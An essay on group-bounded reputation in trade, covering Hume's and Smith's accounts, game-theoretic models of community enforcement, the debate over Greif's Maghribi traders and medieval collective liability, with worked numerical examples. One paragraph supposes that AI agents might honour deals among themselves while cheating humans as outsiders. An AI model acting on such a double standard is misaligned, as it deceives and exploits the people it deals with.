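# Group-Bounded Reputation and Double Standards Toward Outsiders in Trade

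## Reputation in trade and where it stops

Group-bounded reputation depends only on how a trader treats members of his own group, called insiders, and not on how he treats outsiders. A merchant with a good reputation of this kind may pay every debt to insiders on time and still sell an outsider less than the weight he paid for, and insiders will go on dealing with him. The general question is whether a reputation for honoring deals protects everyone a trader deals with or only the people whose opinion he needs.

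Adam Smith's *Lectures On Jurisprudence*, given at Glasgow in the 1760s, provide an early description of the pattern among London's stock dealers. Men in Change Alley bought and sold stocks for delivery at a later date. The law gave no redress if one of them failed to deliver, but they kept their bargains because the others soon turned out anyone who did not, and called him a "lame duck". The same men spread false reports of victories, or of a war that would drag on, depending on which way they wanted prices to move, and Smith blames them for filling the newspapers with invasions that nobody had planned. Smith does not remark on the contrast, and the false reports may well have misled some dealers too, but nothing in his account suggests that dealers were punished for lying to the public.

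### Why a promise needs something behind it

This question arises because the two sides of a trade seldom meet their obligations at the same moment. At the Champagne fairs, the great markets of northern France in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants brought samples and, when the goods on hand ran out, exchanged promises to deliver more of the same quality later. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) point out in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* that virtually every transaction except on-the-spot barter gives somebody a chance to cheat.

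David Hume (1740), in *Of the obligation of promises*, gives the example of two farmers. Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow. We would both gain if I helped you today and you helped me tomorrow, but I know you have no particular kindness for me, and I do not trust you to return the help out of gratitude. I leave you to work alone, you do the same to me, and we both lose our harvests. Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, makes the general point that people will not enter a bargain with someone who cannot commit to fulfilling their obligations.

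Hume argues that repeated dealing lets people cooperate without affection. I help you because I expect another service in return, and you return it because you want the exchange to continue. He describes a promise as a form of words by which a man accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks it. Milgrom and colleagues describe the continuing relationship as a bond, an asset that the cheat forfeits.

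The size of the bond depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next season's income is worth today. If a trader earns the same amount each season by dealing honestly, all the seasons after this one are together worth δ/(1−δ) times that amount. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the game theory, gives the standard condition that the threat of ending the relationship keeps a person honest as long as his one-time gain from cheating is no larger than this sum.

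Honesty is easier between people who deal with each other often than between people who deal rarely. Smith says a dealer who makes twenty contracts a day will not risk his reputation on one of them, while people who seldom deal with one another "can gain more by a smart trick than they can lose". His example of people who seldom deal is nations, which negotiate two or three times in a century and whose ambassadors pride themselves on small frauds. He adds that France had had a bad name with the British since Louis XIV without any harm to its interest or splendor. By the same reasoning, he thought the Dutch kept their word better than the English, and the English better than the Scots, because they did more business. He gave no weight to national character.

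### Punishment by people the cheat did not harm

Punishment is bilateral when only the victim stops dealing with the cheat. This is a weak threat if the victim is a customer who was unlikely to come back anyway. Multilateral punishment is stronger because everyone in a group stops dealing with a person who cheated any one of them, as the dealers of Change Alley did with a "lame duck" who defaulted.

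Milgrom and colleagues show how reputation can keep traders honest even if they may never meet the same partner twice. In their model, an honest deal earns each side 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns *a*, which is more than 1, and the partner loses *β*. Anyone who cheats without cause is cheated in his next deal by whichever honest merchant he meets. He must deal honestly in that deal, and afterwards he is back in good standing. A merchant who declines to punish him becomes an offender too. These rules sustain themselves if the discount factor δ is at least as large as both *β*/(1+*β*) and (*a*−1)/(1+*β*). The first condition makes an offender willing to accept his punishment, and the second makes cheating unprofitable. With *a* at 4 and *β* at 3, both thresholds are 0.75.

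The condition holds in whatever order the merchants meet, but the rule does require information, since the next merchant has to know whom he is facing. Milgrom and colleagues conclude that the obstacle in a large community is the cost of information, and they interpret the private judges of the medieval "law merchant" as a way of getting just enough of it to the right people. Almendares (2025) notes in a review, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, that it is doubtful whether this body of law ever existed as a legal code. The model does not depend on such a code having existed.

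Kandori (1992) supplied the general theory in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*. He proved, under two very different assumptions about what people know, that self-interested people who keep changing partners can keep each other honest, because cheating one person brings sanctions from others.

In the more practical version, each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes systematically with his conduct. A trader needs to see only his partner's label, not his history, for a community to sustain any pattern of dealing that benefits everyone in it. The hard part of the proof, as the blogger yyasuda (2005) explains in a note on the paper, is keeping innocent people willing to follow the rule when many of those around them are guilty. Kandori solves this by building in some forgiveness.

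Honesty can survive even when people know nothing beyond their own experience, through what game theorists call contagion. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe how a person who is cheated goes on to cheat all his later partners, who do the same to theirs, until the cheating reaches the person who started it. If he is patient enough, this prospect deters him from cheating in the first place.

Later work casts doubt on contagion. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) find in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that a few "bad types" who never cooperate make cooperation among anonymous traders impossible in large groups. Letting people recognize one another does not help much if any given pair rarely meets. But Wolitzky reports that a large community can again enforce honesty, under fairly mild conditions, if partners can tell each other before they deal what they think of everybody else. The version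 of Kandori's result with talk or records is therefore the one likely to hold among real traders.

The mathematics of reputation does not determine whose complaints count. A rule that marks a trader down for cheating a fellow member, but not for cheating a stranger, can keep members perfectly honest with one another without benefiting strangers.

### A worked example

Suppose a trader earns 10 a season from insiders and has a discount factor of 0.9. Next season's 10 is worth 9 to him today, the following season's is worth 8.1, and all future seasons together are worth 90. An outsider who visits once every 20 seasons offers him a deal that yields 10 if he honors it and 40 if he cheats. The outsider's next visit is worth 10 × 0.9²⁰ today, or about 1.2, and all later visits add less than 0.2, so the outsider's future business is worth about 1.4.

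Cheating gains the trader 30. It costs him the 1.4, plus the spillover, which is the loss of business with insiders that follows from cheating an outsider. Let p be the chance that insiders hear of it and stop dealing with him. Then cheating costs 1.4 + 90p in all, and honesty pays only if

1.4 + 90p > 30, that is, if p is greater than about 0.32.

The outsider's own power to punish has little effect. Threatening to stay away would protect him only if he visited far more often. Visiting every second season would make his business worth about 43, enough to protect him, but the 27 or so from visiting every third season would be too little.

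The threshold depends heavily on the trader's patience. It falls to about 0.13 at a discount factor of 0.95 and rises to about 0.75 at 0.8, because an impatient trader cares less about losing his friends later. The outsider's own friends also matter. If he belongs to a company of twenty merchants who take turns visiting, one each season, and tell each other everything, then cheating one of them costs the trader 90 in lost business with the company, so he stays honest even when p is zero.

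The calculations assume a trader who cares only about money. Hume thought that people first keep promises out of self-interest and later also come to feel morally bound to keep them. A trader who feels morally bound to keep promises to everyone may be honest at any value of p.

### Whether insiders hear, and whether they mind

The chance p is the chance that insiders hear of the cheating multiplied by the chance that, having heard, they mind enough to stop dealing with the trader. Suppose they hear of it 80% of the time. If they would then drop him 30% of the time, p is 0.24 and he cheats. If they would drop him 50% of the time, p is 0.40 and he does not. If either chance is zero, the trader's reputation among insiders does not protect the outsider.

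Whether other traders hear how someone treated an outsider depends on distance, language, and whether the outsider has anyone to tell. Online marketplaces have made this information easier to spread. A buyer on eBay who receives bad goods can leave a rating that every later buyer sees, and Wolitzky cites a large literature finding that such systems work in practice, though they still lose information. In 2006 and 2007, eBay sellers often rated buyers right after buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad, so a buyer who complained honestly risked a bad rating in return. In 2008 the company stopped letting sellers rate buyers in this way. Records are also less reliable when the person they describe controls them. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, lets people choose which evidence of their past to disclose, and finds that cooperation can then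 fail altogether among people whose expected time in the market is neither short nor long.

Getting a group's members to mind when one of them cheats an outsider is harder than making sure they hear about it. One source of minding is indirect self-interest. If strangers cannot tell the members apart, each member's cheating spoils business for the rest, who then have a reason to stop it. *Sustaining Group Reputation*, a laboratory study of trade with strangers, identifies two tools for this that a lone trader lacks: information sharing and in-group punishment. These correspond closely to hearing and minding. Punishing members of one's own group for wronging outsiders is called in-group policing.

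Without such a reason, pressure tends to stop at the edge of the group. Wolitzky recounts a study by Miguel and Gugerty of the minutes of school committee meetings in rural western Kenya. Committees in ethnically mixed areas put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, and their schools had less money. Miguel and Gugerty attribute this to the difficulty of sanctioning people outside one's own group. The evidence concerns contributions to a common fund, not trade, but the limit on who can punish whom is the same.

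The Maghribi traders, a group of eleventh-century merchants, paid the agents who sold their goods in distant ports well enough that cheating was not worth the risk. Avner Greif's model of this trade relies on news that traveled among insiders. Medieval towns practiced collective liability, under which any member of a group could be made to pay for another member's default. This gave a debtor's neighbors a reason to care how he behaved abroad.

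### Refusing outsiders and cheating them

Exclusion, which means refusing to deal with outsiders or giving them worse terms, is easy to confuse with exploitation, which means breaking promises to them or deceiving them. A merchant who charges strangers 12 for what his friends get at 10, but delivers exactly what he said he would, has excluded the strangers to a degree without exploiting them.

In the worked example, an outsider who knows that p is below 0.32 knows that the trader will cheat, so he stays away or insists that the trader perform first. The trader then loses the 10 he would have earned by dealing honestly. A double standard that everybody knows about therefore tends to end in exclusion, which leaves both sides worse off. Exploitation happens only when an outsider deals anyway, because he has misjudged p or has nobody better to deal with.

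Excluding outsiders can also help a group's members deal honestly with each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that a community which a few bad types would otherwise ruin can split into smaller groups and cooperate within them, though some trade is lost. Wolitzky describes markets in which newcomers have to accept poor terms for a while, which stops a cheat from simply coming back under another name. How readily a group trades with strangers, and on what terms, therefore does not show whether its members would cheat a stranger they did business with.

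The same question has recently come up about AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps toward a goal, for example by buying, selling or negotiating. Some people expect that advanced AIs would keep their agreements with one another because each would need the others' trust long into the future, but they disagree about whether AIs would treat humans the same way. In the terms of the example, humans would be the outsiders, and p would be the chance that other AIs learned that an AI had cheated a human and dealt less with it.

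## The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim West, which in the eleventh century covered North Africa west of Egypt, Sicily and Muslim Spain. They traded all over the Muslim Mediterranean, and their two main centers were Fustat, now part of Old Cairo, and Qayrawan in Tunisia. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, explained their trade by a reputation that mattered to every member of the group. Economists often cite his explanation to show that merchants can manage without courts. Historians who work on the merchants' letters that Greif used have disputed it.

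The traders' letters come from the geniza of a synagogue in Fustat, a storeroom for old papers that might contain the name of God, which Jewish custom forbids throwing away. It also held accounts, contracts and medical prescriptions. The merchants mostly wrote Arabic in Hebrew characters. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents concerning known traders, mainly letters between merchants and the people who sold for them. S. D. Goitein, another leading editor of the collection, estimated that Maghribis wrote at least 80 percent of the business letters. A foreigner with a grievance against a Maghribi would probably have sent his letter somewhere else, so the collection shows the insiders' side.

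Sailing with one's own cargo was slow, costly and dangerous. A merchant in Fustat therefore preferred to ship his goods to an overseas agent, say in Palermo, who unloaded them, paid the customs and bribes, and decided when to sell, to whom and at what price. Because the merchant could not watch him, the agent could falsely report poor prices and pocket the difference, or disappear with everything.

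About three quarters of the relationships between Maghribi merchants and their agents were "formal friendships", in which two merchants sold goods for each other without pay. Greif (2012) points out in *The Maghribi traders* that an unpaid overseas agent was hard to sue, and that the Maghribis knew of contracts that would have given them more legal protection.

### A boycott by people who had lost nothing

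Greif calls the group a coalition. In his 1989 account, members hired only other members, and none would hire a man who had cheated while working for a member. If a known cheat later sent out goods of his own, a member who robbed him did not count as a cheat. Most Maghribis were exposed to both penalties, because 71 percent of the traders who appear repeatedly in Greif's sample worked both as merchants and as overseas agents, compared with 21 percent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa.

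Multilateral punishment of this kind works only if traders hear how others have behaved. About 15 percent of the letters' content discusses other traders' behavior, more than any subject except reports of transactions.

Samhun ben Da'ud, a trader in Qayrawan, complained that letters full of condemnation had reached everyone and were ruining his reputation. One translation says they reached everyone "here", meaning only people in Qayrawan, but Greif replies that a translator added the word. The difference is small, because the news had crossed half the Mediterranean from Fustat and reached Samhun through his own neighbors.

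Abun ben Zedaka, who lived in Jerusalem, suffered more. He was rumored to have embezzled a Maghribi elder's money. He wrote to a former associate, Hayyim, that Hayyim was now ashamed to receive his letters, and that nobody had ever faced such rejection. In another letter he said that no one in those lands would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg found that he eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

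The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argue in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work. They read Abun's troubles as a legal matter, relying on a translation in which his accuser had heard the charge in a "court". Greif answers that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any hall where people gathered. His reading is more convincing, since Abun complains about people who shunned him and not about a judge. However, the letters do not show that everyone shunned him, or for how long.

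Around 1040 Yaqub ben Ibrahim of Fustat accused his overseas agent in Tunisia, Yahya ben Musa, of keeping the revenue from a sale. Yahya wrote that people had turned hostile and that debtors were conspiring not to pay. They owed the money to his late father's estate, so Edwards and Ogilvie infer that the boycott was not aimed at Yahya's own business. But Yahya was responsible for his father's obligations, so he bore the loss himself. His name later appears on a list of people receiving charity. After going to court several times without result, Yaqub threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. The head of the Jews in North Africa consoled Yahya by saying that people also remembered Yaqub's earlier false claims.

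Khalluf ben Musa of Palermo sold another man's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He owed the other man nothing, but he shared the gain with him. Khalluf was planning to do less business with this man, so Greif infers that he was protecting his reputation with other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted an easy end to the partnership, and a single letter cannot rule that out.

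### Why a merchant shuns a man who never cheated him

A merchant who joins a boycott turns away someone who might have served him well. The 1993 model gives a reason for doing so that doesn't depend on loyalty or indignation, and Harbord's *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (2006) restates that reason briefly.

Each season a merchant offers an overseas agent a wage, W. An honest agent earns W. An agent who cheats earns α, and the merchant gets nothing and dismisses him. An honest agent can also lose his job through forced separation, with probability τ each season, because a trade route shifts or the merchant goes bankrupt. He then finds another merchant with probability h each season, and earns an outside wage w while he waits. A known cheat never finds another merchant and earns w forever.

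Let V be the value today of holding a position, U the value of being out of work with a good name, and C the value of being out of work as a known cheat. With the discount factor δ, these are

V = W + (1−τ)δV + τδU

U = hV + (1−h)(w + δU)

C = w/(1−δ)

Honesty pays if V is at least α + δC, which is the gain from cheating once plus the life that follows.

Suppose δ is 0.9, τ is 0.2, w is 1, α is 10 and h is 0.5. A known cheat earns 1 a season forever, which is worth 10. Cheating is therefore worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, and the position must also be worth 19. Being out of work with a good name is then worth about 18.2, nearly as much as having a position, because a new one usually comes soon. Putting these numbers into the first equation gives a wage of 19 − 0.72 × 19 − 0.18 × 18.2, or about 2.05.

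If merchants forgave cheats and rehired them as readily as anyone else, a cheat would lose little more than his current position. The same equations, with U in place of C, then give a wage of about 6.8. Suppose a merchant's gross gain from using an overseas agent is 11 and he can make 5 without one, so he will pay an agent at most 6. At a wage of 2.05 he hires an agent and keeps almost 9, but at 6.8 he hires no one and the overseas trade does not happen.

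Suppose a known cheat asks a merchant he has never harmed for work. Other merchants will not hire him if he loses this position too, so he has only 10 to fall back on, where an honest man has 18.2. He therefore has less to lose by cheating again, and it takes about 3.5 a season to keep him honest. The merchant saves nearly 1.5 by hiring someone with a clean name. This is true even if he thinks the cheat's character is no worse than other men's, as long as he expects the other merchants to shun the cheat.

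The boycott depends on that expectation. Greif notes that if merchants expect only the victim and those close to him to react, an uninvolved merchant has no reason to turn the cheat away. Forced separation also matters, because if honest agents never lost their positions, other merchants' good opinion would be worth nothing to them. In the example, an honest agent and a cheat would both cost 1.9, and the merchant would not care which he hired.

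Harbord points out that the model explains why merchants will not hire an agent who has cheated someone else, but not why the victim dismisses him. If finding a replacement costs anything and other merchants cannot see what happened, the victim does better to keep the agent, and overseas agents who foresee this will cheat. Harbord's remedy comes from the Maghribis' practice of shunning an accused agent only until he had compensated his victim. This also avoids losing a useful partner over a false accusation.

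It is also unclear how merchants paid the wage. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, observes that formal friends exchanged services of equal value, which leaves no obvious room for a premium. Greif suggested to her that merchants might have paid it in better service, but she objects that this would only have increased what the other man owed in return. The model is best read as an account of why a shared threat lowers the wage needed to keep agents honest, since the figure of 2.05 does not correspond to any payment in the letters.

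### An accusation from an outsider

Suppose an Italian merchant writes to Fustat that a Maghribi has sold his goods and kept the money, and every reader believes him. The rule Greif described covers a man who cheated while working for a member, so no reader expects the others to stop hiring the accused. If he loses his position, his prospects among Maghribis are still worth 18.2, and paying him 2.05 is still enough to keep him honest with them. A Maghribi merchant would therefore gain nothing by refusing on principle to hire him.

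When a trader cheats an outsider, it is therefore as rational for members to ignore it as it is for them to join the boycott when the victim is a member. They hear of the cheating but keep trading with him, so his chance of losing their business is close to zero, far below the 0.32 that kept the trader in the earlier example honest. This can happen even if the members treat one another decently and each of them disapproves of what he did.

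The model does not require the group to punish only those who cheat its members. If every Maghribi expected the rest to shun a man who had robbed an Italian, that man would become more likely to cheat Maghribis, and they would benefit from shunning him. A rule that protected outsiders would therefore sustain itself, just as a rule that protects only members does. A group has an incentive to keep whichever rule it already has, and a single merchant cannot change it by behaving differently.

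The possibility of false accusations gives members another reason to discount an outsider's word. When accused men pay compensation, a merchant can gain by inventing a charge. A member who does this risks his reputation, as Yaqub's earlier false claims had evidently damaged his. An outsider with no standing in the group does not run this risk, so his complaint is weaker evidence even when it is true.

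An Italian merchant can still hire a Maghribi agent if he pays enough. An agent who robs him collects 10 and goes back to looking for work among other Maghribis, for a total worth of about 26.4. To make honesty worth that much, the Italian has to pay about 4.1 a season, twice what a Maghribi merchant pays the same agent. This higher wage is a form of exclusion. If the Italian hears that Maghribis are honest and offers only 2.05, the agent will do better by robbing him. The Italian is then exploited because he mistook a reputation among insiders for a general one.

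An Italian agent hired by a Maghribi merchant has as little to lose as a known cheat, because other Maghribis won't hire him later however he behaves now. He therefore costs the same 3.5. Greif expects members to use outsiders only where the extra profit covers that cost, and he adds that widespread use of outsiders would weaken the boycott. In the example, if Maghribis could earn 3 a season elsewhere instead of 1, a boycott would deter them less, and the wage needed to keep them honest with one another would rise from 2.05 to about 3.8.

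Greif uses this reasoning to explain why the Maghribis formed no agency relations with the Jewish traders of Italy, who were active in the same period. The Maghribis did not form these relations even though they had communal ties with the Italian Jewish traders and thought that trade with the Christian world was the most profitable there was.

The explanation is plausible, but the model alone does not establish it. In the example, an outsider costs only 1.5 more a season than a member, and a lucrative enough route would have covered that. The real gap may have been wider, because Maghribi traders usually had money of their own passing through other members' hands, which those members could withhold, as Yahya found. An Italian had no such money for them to withhold. Religious hostility is unlikely to be the reason, since the Italians were also Jews and the letters record much cooperation with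 Muslims. Distance or politics may have played a part.

The Italians were excluded, but nothing in Greif's evidence suggests that the Maghribis made a practice of robbing them. The two groups sent each other no goods, so they had little to steal. Fear of exploitation may well have led to the exclusion, since neither side could count on the other's community to punish a theft.

There is some evidence of trouble in the Maghribis' dealings with outsiders. In a random sample of 83 documents, Greif found two legal disputes over agency among Maghribis, two over debts with Muslim traders, and one with a Jew who was not a Maghribi. Three of the five disputes therefore involved outsiders, though outsiders made up only a small share of overseas agents. The cases his critics cite include four partnerships with non-Jews, two of which ended in a legal dispute. A Maghribi who quarrelled with his Christian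 partner said that the partner had used a false witness against him, and absconded to avoid the trial.

These numbers are very small, and they do not show who was in the wrong. Outsiders were also customers and debtors much more often than overseas agents, and a partnership that ends in court is more likely to leave a record than one that goes well. The pattern could mean that people took outsiders to court because gossip would not reach them, or that Maghribis cheated outsiders more often.

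### The dispute over courts and membership

If courts were the main thing keeping Maghribis honest, it would matter much less whom their gossip protected, because an outsider could sue. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, an earlier version of their article, stress that people outside the Maghribi community could use the same courts. The Jewish courts served the whole Jewish community, and there were also Muslim judges and the sultan. Merchants sometimes registered the same transaction in both a Muslim and a Jewish court. Jewish officials reserved the right to hand debtors over to the Muslim authorities, who sent soldiers to make debtors pay in some conflicts between Maghribis.

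Greif replies that he never denied that the Maghribis used courts, and that his claim concerns only whether a court could make an overseas agent trustworthy before the agent received the goods. By his count, the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain at most four lawsuits over agency among Maghribis, all before Jewish courts. The Jewish court had trouble finding people who moved, and it awarded neither damages nor interest on late payment. In one of the four cases, a merchant formed a partnership around 1075 and got neither money nor accounts from his partner. He sued in 1085, after hearing that his partner was in Fustat.

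The number of lawsuits is inconclusive, as Greif concedes, because a court may have few cases either when nobody dares to cheat or when the court is so useless that nobody bothers to sue. The critics add that cases written in Arabic script for Muslim courts were less likely to end up in a geniza. Greif answers that many Arabic documents did, including legal ones, and that the Maghribis' letters would have mentioned lawsuits that went to Muslim judges. His better evidence is the popularity of formal friendship, since merchants who relied on judges would be unlikely to have chosen the arrangement that judges protected least.

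On membership, Edwards and Ogilvie point to Maghribis who did business with non-Maghribis. Greif checked their references and found six to ten Muslim partners or overseas agents and at least 550 Maghribi ones, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.8 percent. By comparison, in Genoa, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18.3 percent of the value that went abroad through overseas agents between 1155 and 1164.

The contrast is imperfect because the Maghribi figure counts only Muslims as outsiders, while the Genoese figure counts everybody from outside the city, including neighbors and fellow Christians. A fair comparison would also count Jews from outside the Maghreb, but it is unclear who belonged to the group. The traders wrote of "our associates" more often than of "Maghribis", and Goldberg has suggested that the phrase meant Arab Jewish traders in general. Greif accepts that his argument would work just as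 well with that larger group. The definition matters a good deal for a Jewish trader from Egypt, who would be an insider under the broader one and an outsider under the narrower one.

Greif also says that his critics attack a closed and exclusive coalition that he never proposed, and that his theory predicts hiring within the group but does not require it. But his 1989 definition said that each member "will employ only member agents", so the critics did not invent the idea. The later, looser version is easier to defend because it makes dealing with outsiders expensive without forbidding it, so one would expect to find a handful of Muslim overseas agents.

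Both sides quote Goldberg, who has read the letters closely. In her 2005 dissertation, she says that the merchant community did much of the enforcing in agency relations, more than the legal system did. In *Making Reputation Work*, Goldberg (2011) accepts much of the criticism of Greif but thinks the merchants as a group did help enforce agreements, though not in the way he proposed. By 2012 she was more skeptical. In passages that Bernstein quotes, she calls reputation "a very minor plank" on a framework of markets and law, and finds no evidence that the community ever shut out a full merchant or had the power to do so.

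That last finding is the most damaging to the model, in which a cheat never works again. Abun's associates were ashamed of him and his business suffered, but he later cleared his name. Greif replied, in correspondence with Bernstein, that a complete boycott was never necessary. The equations partly support him. If a cheat finds work half as often as an honest man, with a chance of 0.25 a season, honest men cost about 4.4, which is still below the 6 that the merchant can afford. Partial shunning can therefore sustain trade, but honest men cost more than twice as much as they would under a complete boycott.

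Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements informally. All sides agree that the traders used courts for some purposes and cared about their reputations. They disagree about how much courts and reputation each contributed to enforcement, and about whether the traders formed a bounded group at all.

Bernstein tries to explain how reputation could have worked without a formal coalition. She studied about 200 of the letters in English translation and found a small-world network, in which the traders of each city knew one another well and a few ties linked the cities. Because news could pass along these ties, a merchant could ask about an agent before hiring him and did not have to follow everyone's conduct. Word of cheating could have spread widely enough for traders to punish the cheat even if nobody kept a list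 of members or had the power to expel anyone. She thinks the historians' objections, including that the traders used legal forms, are compatible with an order that relied very little on courts.

If she is right, insiders and outsiders were less sharply divided than in Greif's model, because a man's protection depended on how many steps separated him from the people his partner needed. Even one well-placed friend would have made a stranger safer. Some Muslims in the letters had such friends. In two cases a Maghribi asked another to host one or two Muslims he knew, and he wrote of two of these men that a merchant could safely give them goods to carry.

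## Medieval towns that answered for their members' debts abroad

An Italian who wrote to Fustat about a dishonest Maghribi could not give the other Maghribis any reason to care. But if a Pisan failed to pay a debt to a Florentine, a court in Florence might seize the goods of any Pisan in the city, which gave Pisans who had cheated nobody a reason to want the debt paid. *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange* (Greif, 2006) calls this collective liability the community responsibility system and argues that it let European merchants trade on credit with strangers they never expected to meet again, at a time when no central court could make a debtor in one city pay a creditor in another.

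Most towns west of the Baltic and the Adriatic became communes in this period, governing themselves and running their own courts. The local elite controlled these courts, and the judges favored local people. German courts treated merchants from elsewhere as "guests" and widely discriminated against them. A lender who sued alone in his debtor's home town had little reason to expect a fair hearing.

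### From a default to a settlement

Suppose a Pisan borrows money in Florence, promises to repay it there, and goes home without paying. The lender complains to the Florentine court and produces the debt contract, which a borrower normally takes back when he pays. If the judges believe the lender, they impound the goods of the Pisans in Florence and ask the authorities in Pisa for compensation. The Pisan court makes its own inquiry. If it agrees with the complaint, it fines the defaulter enough to cover the loan, the interest and everybody's costs, and sends the money to Florence. The Florentine court pays the lender and returns the goods. If Pisa refuses, the Florentines keep the goods and the two cities stop trading.

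Greif models this sequence formally in a chapter of his 2006 book, *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy*. The Pisan judges in the model care only about the total income of Pisans now living. If they looked at this one case alone, they would side with the defaulter, because the money he kept makes Pisa richer. They rule against him because the other Pisans would otherwise lose more than he gained. Greif concludes that the lender can expect impartial justice because the court is partial to Pisans.

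The fine also deters a merchant who no longer needs a good reputation. A man on his last trading journey has nothing to fear from a boycott, so if that were the only penalty, a lender who knew this would not lend to him. But the younger merchants of his town need to go on trading, so their court will fine him even in his last season.

In the earlier example of a trader tempted to cheat a rare visitor, the outcome depended on p, the chance that insiders heard of the cheating and minded it. Seizure ensures both, since the Pisans hear of the default when they lose their goods, and they mind because the goods are theirs.

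Towns had rules for recovering the cost from the debtor who caused it. Greif gathers many of them in the part of the book titled *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*. Under the charters of Pontefract (1194), Leeds (1208) and Great Yarmouth (1272), a man whose default led to the seizure of a neighbor's goods had to compensate the neighbor or lose his property and his place in the town. Some English boroughs paid the foreign creditor out of their own funds and then claimed twice the amount from the debtor.

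### When a town would pay

Greif's Proposition 10.1 gives two conditions under which the sequence sustains itself. In the model, a borrower makes a profit of g if he repays and keeps more if he defaults. The lender risks a loan l to earn interest i, which is more than the r he would earn by not lending. Complaining costs him c, and checking the complaint costs his own court C_L and the borrower's court C_B. Of the N_B borrowers, I_B have goods in the lender's town when the dispute breaks out. Each man's seized goods are worth g minus the storage damage d.

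The debtor's town pays if

g·N_B·S + I_B·(g − d) ≥ i + l + c + C_L + C_B

and the creditor's town gives the goods back if

(i − r)·N_B·S ≥ (g − d)·N_B

where S is the sum of (T − t)·δ^(t+1) from t = 0 to t = T − 1. S adds up the future seasons, with later ones discounted by δ. T is the length of a merchant's life in seasons, and T − t shrinks as t grows because Greif counts only people alive today, fewer of whom will still be trading each year.

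The debtor's town must value its future trade, together with the goods at stake, at more than the cost of settling the dispute. The creditor's town must expect to earn more from years of further lending than from keeping the foreigners' goods once.

Suppose a Pisan defaults on a debt of 300 in Florence, including interest, and the complaint and inquiries cost another 20. If Pisa's trade with Florence is worth 500 a year, then at a discount factor of 0.9 all its future trade there is worth 4,500 today. Losing even one year of trade would cost Pisa more than 320, so it pays. A small town whose trade in Florence is worth 20 a year has only 180 to lose, so it does better to protect its defaulter and give up the trade. Paying is the better choice only for towns whose trade there is worth more than about 36 a year.

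Seizing goods can change a small town's decision. If its merchants have goods worth 150 in Florence that day, the town stands to lose 330 and will pay. Greif's formula therefore implies that seizure matters most where there is little trade, and that once trade has grown, the threat of losing it is enough. Practice did move in that direction. In the early thirteenth century, Italian towns often gave merchants time to leave before seizures began. A German law of 1231 made such a grace period mandatory throughout the Holy Roman Empire, and by the early fourteenth century merchants in Florence usually had a month.

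A Florentine who has done this arithmetic will lend the small town's merchants at most 160 when they have no goods in the city, because their town would settle a debt only up to that amount. Its merchants get less credit, which is a form of exclusion. A lender who doesn't consider how much the town has to lose, and lends 300, may be exploited.

The condition on the creditor's town protects visitors from that town's court. Suppose the Pisans have goods worth 1,000 in Florence, and the Florentines earn only 50 a year by lending to them, a future income worth 450 today. The Florentine judges would gain by inventing a default and keeping the goods, so sensible Pisans would stay away. Lending would have to bring in more than 111 a year for the Pisans to believe the judges' promise not to invent defaults.

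### Proving where a merchant came from

This system fails if the lender does not know who his debtor is. Most ordinary people had no surname, forgery was common, and a man who meant to default would give a false name and a false town. But a merchant's own townsmen knew him, and Greif argues that they vouched for him. In the model, a town pays for an office abroad to certify its members, which is worthwhile as long as the office costs less than the value of the trade it makes possible.

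Merchants from one town traveled together, lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts. At the Champagne fairs, many communities had their own lodgings and storehouses, a consul with legal authority over his fellow townsmen, and scribes. A contract in the handwriting of a town's scribe was evidence that a member of that town had taken on the debt. The only surviving record of such a scribe's work at the fairs is a set of fifteen contracts that an Italian wrote in 1296, which name people from twelve communities. In Bruges, merchants instead rented houses from local people, and the landlord answered for his tenant's debts.

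Boerner and Ritschl, in *Communal Responsibility and the Coexistence of Money and Credit Under Anonymous Matching*, compare citizenship in this system to a credit card. The seller does not know the buyer, but he knows the buyer belongs to a group from which he can collect. They find that people would use both money and credit in this economy, as long as credit costs something to use.

### How common the practice was

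The earliest English example Greif cites is a charter that Henry I granted to London in the early 1130s. If a man who owed money to a Londoner would neither pay nor come to London to dispute the debt, the citizens could seize goods from the borough, village or county where he lived. By 1256, towns with 65 percent of England's urban population had charter clauses that allowed and regulated such seizures, counting only places that had at least 5,000 people by 1300. Greif treats the 65 percent as a lower bound because about half of the charters from some 500 chartered towns survive. Of the charters, 35 refer to the earlier charter of Lincoln. He sees this as towns learning from one another, though it could also mean that clerks were copying a standard text.

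Letters are better evidence that people acted on the rules. Of the 139 surviving letters on economic matters that the mayor of London wrote or received between 1324 and 1333, 59 explicitly mention the liability of a whole community. The mayor expected officials in other towns to act because their own merchants would otherwise suffer. Only about a quarter of these letters concern commercial transactions, and the rest deal with stolen goods or disputed tolls. The letters show that Londoners took collective liability seriously, but they are weaker evidence of how often it got a loan repaid.

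Florence has the richest records. Of its 44 surviving commercial treaties from the early twelfth century to 1300, 33 contain rules on collective liability, and these treaties name at least 23 other Italian towns where it applied. Some of the thirteenth-century treaties, however, tried to limit or abolish the practice.

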